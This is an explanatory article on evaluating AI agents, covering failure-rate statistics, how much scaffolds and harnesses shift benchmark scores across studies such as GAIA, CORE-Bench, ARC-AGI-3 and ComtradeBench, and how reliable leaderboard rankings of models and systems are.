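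Two of these measures are easy to misread. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has a true outcome consistency of zero, but the expected estimate from only five runs is 0.2. The Brier score depends on accuracy, even though reliability is meant to be measured separately from it. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.95, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.75, although both are perfectly calibrated.

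The unit in Rabanser and colleagues' study is a pipeline, which combines a model with a scaffold fixed for each benchmark, although they list the results by model name. They warn that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results.

### From test runs to a year of service

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low to a single claimant. Over 10,000 runs, the office should expect one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is

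1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If one run in 10,000 fails, then 10,000 runs will produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one failure is 63% only if failures are independent. Suppose instead that every failure comes from an outage, and each outage affects ten claimants. The same failure rate then means one outage per 100,000 runs, and the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs is about 10%. One run can also cause another to fail, for example when many agents act together.

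Tests without a single failure still leave room for a failure rate above zero. Suppose the office makes 1,000 test runs and the assistant never reveals another claimant's details. If the true rate of such disclosures is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 150 disclosures a year if the office receives 50,000 questions. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs. For a 95% chance of a whole year without a disclosure, the rate has to be about one in a million, and showing that would take about three million clean runs.

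The rule applies to independent runs on cases like those the service will handle. If the 1,000 tests were ten runs each of 100 questions, and all ten runs of a question always gave the same result, the office would have evidence from only 100 cases, and the limit would be 3%.

A public service can supply far more runs than a test, but someone has to record the amount of use as well as the failures. For example, Pan and colleagues counted disengagements, when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224, the most of the four companies, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had the lowest rate per 1,000 miles, at 0.08, and Zoox had the highest, at 0.59.

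Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling slightly, but the decline could have been due to chance once Pan and colleagues allowed for monthly counts that varied about twice as much as independent events would. They report that nobody has yet built a comparable record for AI agents that combines failures, amount of use and software versions.

### Converting between denominators

Each rate supports some conclusions directly, provided that new occasions resemble those in the test. Other conclusions need further information or assumptions.

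| Failures counted per | What the rate supports | What other conclusions need |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The expected number of errors in a given number of steps | For success on a task: how errors cluster, and how often the agent repairs them |
| Task, with one run each | The average success rate on such tasks | For repeated success on the same task: how success rates vary between tasks |
| Task, with *k* runs each | pass@k and pass^k for up to *k* runs | For longer tasks: how the failure rate changes with length |
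| Amount of use in a deployment | The expected number of failures for a given amount of use | For the chance of a year without failures: whether failures are independent and conditions stay the same |

Counting the same evidence in smaller units doesn't make it stronger. The system built by Meyerson and colleagues made over a million moves without an error, so by the rule of three, its error rate is below about three per million moves at 95% confidence. If the error rate were at that limit, another attempt at the puzzle would have only a 5% chance of success. Counting tasks gives the same limit, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5%.

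## How much does the scaffold change the result?

A failure rate measured with one scaffold may not hold with another. An evaluator can measure the scaffold's effect by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing only the scaffold. Researchers have run many such comparisons. In some, the same model's score moved by more than 50 points, while others found no detectable change.

### One model, three loops

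In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model proposes an action, sees the result and proposes the next. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, calls the same model in three roles to divide up the task, carry out the parts and review the work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out in a fresh context that contains the plan.

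Starace measured the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. These are the gaps on the harder questions, GAIA's level 2.

| Model | Gap in points, all errors counted as failures | Gap in points, without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

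The fault arose when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the software could not read. It mostly affected the two scaffolds that plan ahead, and it was the main reason 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. Leaving out the affected runs stops the fault from counting against those scaffolds, but it may also remove some of the harder questions, because the fault occurred while runs were fetching web pages. When Starace kept only the questions that every combination had completed at least once, the gaps stayed close to the lower figures.

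The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a web search and a text editor. Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, but that 28-point gap reflects a change of both tools and loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Gemini scored 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% with planner-then-executor, though the intervals around those scores overlap. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater.

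Chance alone would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores. If a model's true rate were 80% in all three scaffolds, with 258 independent attempts in each, the average gap would still be about four points. GPT-5.5's six-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold affected its score.

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, the prediction held on level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan, so the gaps may differ in typical use.

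### Scaffolds that suit some models

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds written for one test with a generalist scaffold used on several. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, the specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the leaderboard's gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the generalist, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. The generalist was usually cheaper to run.

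Gaps of this size show how much a poor match can lower a score, but a developer choosing between two good coding scaffolds should expect a smaller difference. Some of the losses also came from breakdowns. On three of the leaderboard's other tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

The leaderboard's best-known scaffold result concerns CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. The leaderboard's team had tested models in CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for this task. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 42% to 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. Correcting grading errors raised it to 95%.

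Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later corrected the test in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They fixed or removed tasks that had wrong answers or that agents could solve by a shortcut, and added ten new tasks. The table gives results from both versions.

| Test | Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
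| Original | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Corrected | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% |
| Corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% |
| Corrected | GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points on the original test to 8 points on the corrected test, or three tasks out of 39. The model also had its reasoning mode on in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. The gap for GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad scaffold.

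Nadgir and colleagues read the records of 56 failed runs to see what had gone wrong. Of the 26 failures in CORE-Agent, 14 came from calculating the wrong quantity. A third scaffold, OpenCode, had 20 failures. In 14 of those, it either spent all its time on repeated repairs or could not install the software a paper needed.

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory made the largest of these comparisons in *When Agents Fail*. They analysed 52,168 runs, most of them from four general-purpose scaffolds, each run with the same four models on six tests. They gave every combination the same tasks, permissions and budgets, and ran each task four times. These are the average scores on 45 software repairs.

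| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31% | 63% | 52% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 16% | 49% | 42% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15% | 22% | 25% | 27% |

A buyer would choose DeepSeek after trying the models in Codex CLI, but MiniMax after trying them in OpenCode. The best scaffold also depends on the task. On LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over a very long context, Codex CLI was the best scaffold for all four models. MiniMax scored 87% with Codex CLI and 13% with Pi CLI. On VitaBench, where agents handle requests to services over several turns of conversation, MiniMax scored between 45% and 51% in every scaffold.

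Such gaps can be hard to explain. On ClawMark, a test of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in Codex CLI, although every Codex run ended normally and delivered something the scorer could grade. The researchers found that in 7% of the Codex runs, the model's reasoning described a next action but its output never requested one. The same happened in 41% of the runs in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12, and in none of the OpenCode runs. But within Codex CLI and Pi CLI, the affected runs scored only about a point lower than the others, so most of the gap must have another cause.

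The scaffold OpenCode came first in a ranking that combined the three models tested on all six tasks, and it stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or test. Codex CLI was slightly better for Qwen, however. An office choosing a scaffold before a model can use the combined ranking, but one that already has a model should look at that model's scores.

### What the model receives from earlier steps

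Changing what the scaffold keeps between steps produced the most striking recent gap in scores. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize organisation, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Keeping more information between requests made the runs more successful and cheaper. The 99.9% run, with the Provider Adapter harness, cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run, with the Standard harness, cost about $26,000.

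Each headline score is the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses ranged from 36 points at the maximum effort setting to 80 points at the low one. With the adapter, every score was at least 96.7%, so the test could no longer distinguish between effort settings.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same two changes, retained reasoning and compression (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in finding a harness that raises its own model's score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the claim more credible.

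News reports misused these numbers by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The news site TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still about 55 points more than Sol.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A company that can use those features in its own product will care more about the adapter score.

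### Comparisons that found little difference

METR has checked several times whether the scaffold changes the time horizons it measures. Its default scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. At each step, Triframe prompts the model for several possible actions, has the model rate them and carries out the best. Sceptics expected commercial products to do better because so much work had gone into them. So in February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

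Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a significant advantage over the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected by chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so any real difference probably favoured Triframe.

METR checked whether the test was unfair to the products. It corrected the scores of runs that failed only because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which hardly changed the horizon. But the products normally work with a user who can intervene, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5, and the version that OpenAI adapted for coding might have suited Codex better.

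The result doesn't show that scaffolds are interchangeable. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The products were therefore compared with whichever simple scaffold seemed to suit each model. A test that found no significant difference could also have missed a moderate one.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev found small differences in success between scaffolds and very large ones in token use. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, changing the scaffold moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

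Fifty tasks are too few to rule out moderate effects on the pass rate. If two scaffolds give different results on one task in ten, the 95% interval for the difference in their pass rates extends about nine percentage points either way. The way runs failed is stronger evidence that the scaffolds mattered, because each scaffold's pattern of failure appeared with both models. For example, runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while runs in OpenHands often reached the turn limit.

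Starace summarises two larger studies that also suggest the scaffold's effect is limited. Gringras (2026) tested six models in four configurations on safety benchmarks, with 62,808 observations. The scaffold had only a small effect on the safety scores once the questions had the same format. In other comparisons, a scaffold that rewrites a question may seem to change the model's behaviour when the new wording caused the change.

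Ndzomga (2026) evaluated 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, absolute scores became harder to predict, but the rank order stayed stable. This result is compatible with the reversals in the Shanghai study, because a ranking can be stable over a wide range of models and still be unreliable for the few that a buyer is seriously considering. Suppose ten models score 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A scaffold that moves each score by up to four points cannot change their order. If three models score 70%, 72% and 74%, the same movements could put them in any order.

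### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Many coding agents update themselves, so a user's scaffold can change without the user choosing a new one. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed five open-source scaffolds that averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. When an agent got worse after an update, its users typically blamed the model.

To measure the effect of updates alone, the researchers ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and made many more tool calls.

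According to *Don't Blame the LLM*, a blog post about the study, the share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39% across 35 releases, with a mean of 30.5%. Much of this difference could be chance. If every release had a true rate of 30.5% and made 100 independent runs, the best and worst would differ by about 19 points on average. Repeated runs of a task tend to agree, which would reduce this figure, but a range of 16 points is still poor evidence that any particular release was better or worse. The growth in token use is less likely to be chance, since it follows a clear trend over the releases.

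Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that the changes most likely to precede a drop in quality were those to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages its context. Changes to security features and extensions were safer. These are correlations over 35 releases, and the researchers examined many possible patterns, so some may not hold for other scaffolds.

Every decline that the researchers documented had passed the project's automated tests, which check that the code works but don't measure how well the agent performs. The experiment used one fixed model. If the developers were adapting the scaffold to newer models, the later releases might have improved for users who also switched to those models.

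### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues draw a general conclusion from results of this kind, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. It concerns long tasks and models of comparable ability. For these, they argue, changing the harness often affects the score as much as changing the model, or more. If *B*(*M*, *H*) is the score of model *M* in harness *H*, they define

HV(*M*) = the variance of *B*(*M*, *H*) over different harnesses
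MV(*H*) = the variance of *B*(*M*, *H*) over different models

The thesis is that the variance due to the harness is often comparable to the variance due to the model, or larger. An experiment that tests every model with every harness and finds that the model variance is larger on average would count against it.

They support the thesis with an argument from control theory. A model receives only the context that the harness builds, so it has access to earlier calls only through what the harness includes. They conclude that the ability to recover from errors and stay on course over a long task comes from the harness, and that a better model will not provide it. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. A harness can pass on only the notes that the model writes, and some models write better notes than others. With the same Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol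 7.8%, and ARC Prize noted how precise and compact Astra's notes were.

Much of the published evidence that scaffolds affect results comes from companies with a commercial interest. One main source is a leaderboard by Morph, which makes tools for coding agents. Six leading models differ by only 4.9 points there in one standard scaffold, whereas Opus 4.5 scores 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. Adding Morph's own search tool, WarpGrep, raises scores by about two points. xAI, LangChain and Vercel also reported gains from their own changes. Companies are more likely to publish changes that helped than changes that did nothing, so these reports probably overstate the typical effect. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell scaffolds, found differences of a similar size on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

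Because publicly available figures could not isolate the harness's effect, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs, with two runs of each. The minimal harness had no retries and no compression of long contexts. The improved harness added both, and the full harness also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

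| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average HV was 18.5 square percentage points and the average MV was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. The benefit of the full harness is fairly well supported, because all three models gained 8.5 to 13 points from it. But the ratio depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They selected models close together on a leaderboard, which kept MV small, and harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate, which made HV large.

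The differences between the models may be due to chance alone. If each score came from 200 independent runs and the three models were equally good, chance would produce an average MV of about 8. Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree, which lowers that figure, but even a third of it would exceed the 2.4 in the experiment. The researchers also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Six is the most that three harnesses allow, but six reversals would occur almost half the time if the models were equally good and their order in each harness were random.

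The Shanghai study allows a broader test because it tested each of four models with each of four scaffolds that people actually use. Applying the two formulas to its average scores gives a different ratio of HV to MV for each type of task. The last column leaves out Qwen because the thesis applies only to models of comparable ability, and Qwen had the lowest average score on all four tests.

| Test | HV/MV, four models | HV/MV, without Qwen |
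|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench (planning over a long context) | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench-45 (software repairs) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work at a command line) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| VitaBench (services over several turns) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The scaffold mattered more than the model on LOCA-Bench and less on VitaBench, and removing a single model changed every ratio. These results show that the scaffold can matter more than the model, as the thesis says, but not that it generally does. In broader estimates of variance, neither factor is clearly larger. Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not claim that their ratio of 7.8 is universal. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to sample harnesses, or how to decide which models are comparable without relying on scores that depend on a harness.

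### Why the results differ

A scaffold has more opportunities to help or do harm on long tasks, since it controls what to keep and when to stop at every step. This fits the large effects on LOCA-Bench and ARC-AGI-3, where success depends on information from much earlier in the run. On a short task, the scaffold may only hinder the model. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write one missing method in a program. They did better when they received the file directly than when they had to find it through a scaffold limited to ten steps. One model needed a 75-step limit to do as well with the scaffold as without it.

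Task length cannot be the whole explanation, because METR's suite includes tasks that take people many hours, and the product scaffolds it tested still made no detectable difference. The quality of the scaffolds probably matters too. METR compared competent scaffolds with each other, whereas the largest gaps usually involve a scaffold that lacks something the task requires or works badly with a particular model. Once a scaffold keeps the right information and recovers from ordinary errors, further improvements may help much less.

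Tools can account for part of a gap that researchers attribute to the loop, as in Starace's comparison of ReAct with the planning scaffolds. Adding one tool can also raise a score, as when Chen and colleagues let gpt-4.1 open whole documents. Most comparisons change the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules all at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of 13 coding agents, warns that researchers can't trace a difference in behaviour to one design choice without a common way of describing the designs. An experiment that changed one part at a time would be more informative than another comparison of finished products.

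Developers may also train a model to work with a particular scaffold. The leaderboard's team gave this as one possible reason for Opus 4.5's success in Claude Code. Another was that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder stronger models. Opus 4.6 then did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

More direct evidence comes from the experiment on missing methods, which included a model that researchers had trained further for a scaffold called SWE-agent. This model did better than the original when both used SWE-agent, but not when both worked without a scaffold.

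## When can a score be credited to the model?

The extra training for SWE-agent changed the model, but the gain appeared only inside that scaffold. A team that uses SWE-agent can treat the gain as an improvement in the model, but a team with another scaffold probably can't. When a leaderboard lists agents by the name of their model, readers have to guess which of these teams a score applies to. A score is evidence about a model only if the model's output determined the results. To judge a claim that one model is better than another, readers also need to know whether the models would rank the same way with a different scaffold.

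### Decisions made by the scaffold

ComtradeBench, the test whose scorer accepted invented trade records, also had a scaffold that performed nearly all of the task. The agent collects records from a simulated data service, which returns them one page at a time. The service sometimes returns an error, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit what is left.

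In the original scaffold, ordinary code did all of this, and the model only filled slots in a template, such as which query to run. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, averaged 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard. A script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues, who were auditing their own test, also found that two unrelated open models got exactly the same scores on every run of one task.

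The group repaired the test in two ways. A new scaffold left five decisions to the model: when to retry, when to stop fetching pages, which records were duplicates, which rows were totals, and what to submit. A new scorer compared the submission with the true records. If *P* is the share of submitted records that are correct and *R* is the share of true records that the agent submitted, the new score is

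*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The researchers tested the repairs separately and together on a task with duplicate records to see what each contributed. Seven models each made five runs in each scaffold, and both scorers marked every run. With the old scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data, so a better scorer could not tell them apart. Every model got 0.987 from the old scorer and 1.000 from the new one. The table gives the scores in the new scaffold.

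| Model | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The old scorer separated the models here, but partly for the wrong reasons. Llama got 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, while GPT-5 got only 0.768 for perfect ones. Only the last column reflects how well each model did the task, and four models tie in that column. Over five tasks with ten runs each, those four models' averages ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.924 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored zero on all five.

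Changing the scorer also changed the result of a separate experiment. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that faults that worsen during a run would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. With the old scorer, the GPT-5 results matched this prediction by a margin of 0.011. With the new scorer, the same runs showed no difference.

GPT-4o's runs on the duplicates task show how a model's own decision can determine the result. In all 30 runs, it began by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. In 14 runs it later tried page 1 and completed the task. In the other 16 it repeated the rejected request several times and then submitted no records. Whenever it obtained the records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. The difference between runs therefore belongs to the model, but the score reflects how often GPT-4o recovered from an error,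 not how well it removes duplicates. The service's error message had also wrongly suggested retrying.

Zhang and colleagues derive a general condition from this audit. If *D*_claimed is the set of decisions that a test claims to measure, and *D*_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model, a score can support a claim about the model only if

*D*_claimed ⊆ *D*_model

When a test fails this condition, its designers can either return the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system (here called a pipeline).

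Suppose the benefits office's scaffold runs a search for every question, whatever the model outputs. If the assistant gets 95% of questions right, the score doesn't show that the model can identify which questions require a search. To test that, the office could change the scaffold so that the model has to request each search. It could instead keep the scaffold and report the 95% as a score for the pipeline, which takes less work and is good enough if the office will keep using that scaffold.

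Meeting the condition is not enough. In an intermediate version of ComtradeBench, code handled everything except the decision to retry or skip a page after a fault. No model chose to skip in any of the 120 runs. The decision formally belonged to the model, but a test cannot distinguish between models that all make the same choice, however many runs it includes.

Giving decisions back to a model can also add new demands. In the new scaffold, the model has to copy every record into its submission. Most of Llama's zeros occurred because it fetched records but then submitted an empty set. One task had 750 true records, each taking about 54 tokens, and some models could output at most 6,000 tokens. Even a perfect run by those models would include only about 111 records, for an *F*₁ of 0.26. The researchers left this task out of the main results because it measured the output limit instead of the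 models' decisions.

They also examined τ-bench, the customer-service test. Its scorer checks the final database state, and it correctly failed a run in which they had corrupted one entry. But τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, and no rule specifies which one a leaderboard should use. They ran three models in each scaffold on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6, tasks solved | Haiku 4.5, tasks solved | GPT-4o, tasks solved |
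|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in one scaffold and comes last in another. However, Sonnet with tool-calling solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a repeat, and the largest gap between scaffolds was only four tasks, so the table is weak evidence for any particular change in the models' ranking. The finding that ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models is a little more convincing.

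These gaps don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that τ-bench, too, fails their condition. A model could make every decision that the test is meant to measure and still do better with one set of instructions than another. Showing that a scaffold has taken over a decision requires comparing a version in which code makes that decision with one in which the model does, as Zhang and colleagues did for ComtradeBench. The τ-bench results do raise doubt about whether a ranking of models in one scaffold would hold in the others.

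### Would the ranking hold in other scaffolds?

A school that ranks pupils by their essays has a similar problem. A strict examiner who takes five marks off every essay doesn't change the ranking, but an examiner who prefers ornate prose does, because some pupils gain and others lose. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these effects. The pupils are the *object of measurement*, which is what is being compared. Examiners and essay topics are *facets*, conditions of the measurement that could have been different.

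Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to agent leaderboards. If the aim is to rank models, then models are the object of measurement, and tasks and scaffolds are facets. Ranking reliability is the variance due to lasting differences between the objects, divided by that variance plus the variance of any errors that could change their order. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, it is

*M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MS*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*))

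Here *M* is the variance between models in their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested. *MT* is large if different models do well on different tasks, and *MS* is large if different models suit different scaffolds. *E* covers everything else, including chance. Because each run either succeeds or fails, Hardy and colleagues calculate these variances on the log-odds scale, where *E* is fixed at π²/3, about 3.29.

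A scaffold that helps every model equally is like the strict examiner, so the formula has no term for it. If a buyer wants to rank complete systems, each consisting of a model in a particular scaffold, that help counts in the system's favour. So does a good fit between the two. The formula then becomes

(*M* + *S* + *MS*) / (*M* + *S* + *MS* + (*MT* + *ST* + *E*)/*t*)

where *S* is the variance between scaffolds, and *ST* is large if different scaffolds do well on different tasks. *MS* has moved from the errors to the signal.

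In an invented case, let *M* be 1, *MS* 0.8, *MT* 0.5 and *E* 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.4 + 0.033) = 0.69

Most of the error comes from the 0.4, which is *MS* divided by two. If the models' true averages and the errors are both normally distributed, a reliability of 0.69 means the test puts about 81% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

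| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.71 | 82% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.82 | 86% |

Doubling the number of scaffolds raises the reliability a good deal, but doubling the number of tasks hardly raises it, even though both add the same number of runs. More tasks cannot raise the reliability above *M* / (*M* + *MS*/*s*), because some models benefit more than others from the scaffolds in the test, and adding tasks does not average out that advantage.

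The same runs can rank complete systems very reliably. If *S* is 0.5, *ST* is 0.7 and there are 50 tasks, the system ranking has a reliability of 0.96. A leaderboard that is only a mediocre guide to which model to build on could therefore still be an excellent guide to which finished agent to buy.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each setting of a model's reasoning effort as a separate model.

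| Benchmark | Model ranking | Model ranking with unlimited tasks | System ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| USACO | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
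| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

The system rankings had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, and the model rankings had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841. Again assuming normal distributions, a reliability of 0.148 corresponds to about 63% of pairs of models being in the right order. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

These estimates are much less certain than three decimal places suggest, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Typically one was for general use and another was written for that benchmark, so the scaffolds were not a random sample of those a developer might choose. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, had 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. USACO's 0.375 must therefore depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about the likely size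 of scaffold effects.

A related figure, *inter-scaffold reliability*, measures how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals don't overlap, so these two benchmarks probably differ in how much model rankings depend on the scaffold, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

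CORE-Bench Hard had the most stable ranking even though Opus 4.5's score there nearly doubled in another scaffold. This is partly because its models had the widest range of scores, which makes their order harder to disturb. Reliability in this sense depends on which models are compared. In the invented case, if the models' scores were closer together, with *M* at 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability with two scaffolds would fall from 0.69 to 0.36, even with the same test. Adding a few old, weak models to a leaderboard could raise its reliability.

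Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. If a buyer requires at least 80%, a scaffold that lowers every score by ten points can change the buyer's decision without changing the ranking. The reliability formula must then also include errors that affect all models equally. In the invented case, with two scaffolds and a variance of 3 between easy and hard tasks, this lowers the reliability from 0.69 to 0.57. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of the scores was close to zero on several.

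They also found that the scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score much. They put the probability that *ST* is larger than *MT* at 84%. Two scaffolds with the same average score can therefore fail on different tasks, which matters to an office whose questions resemble only some of the test tasks.

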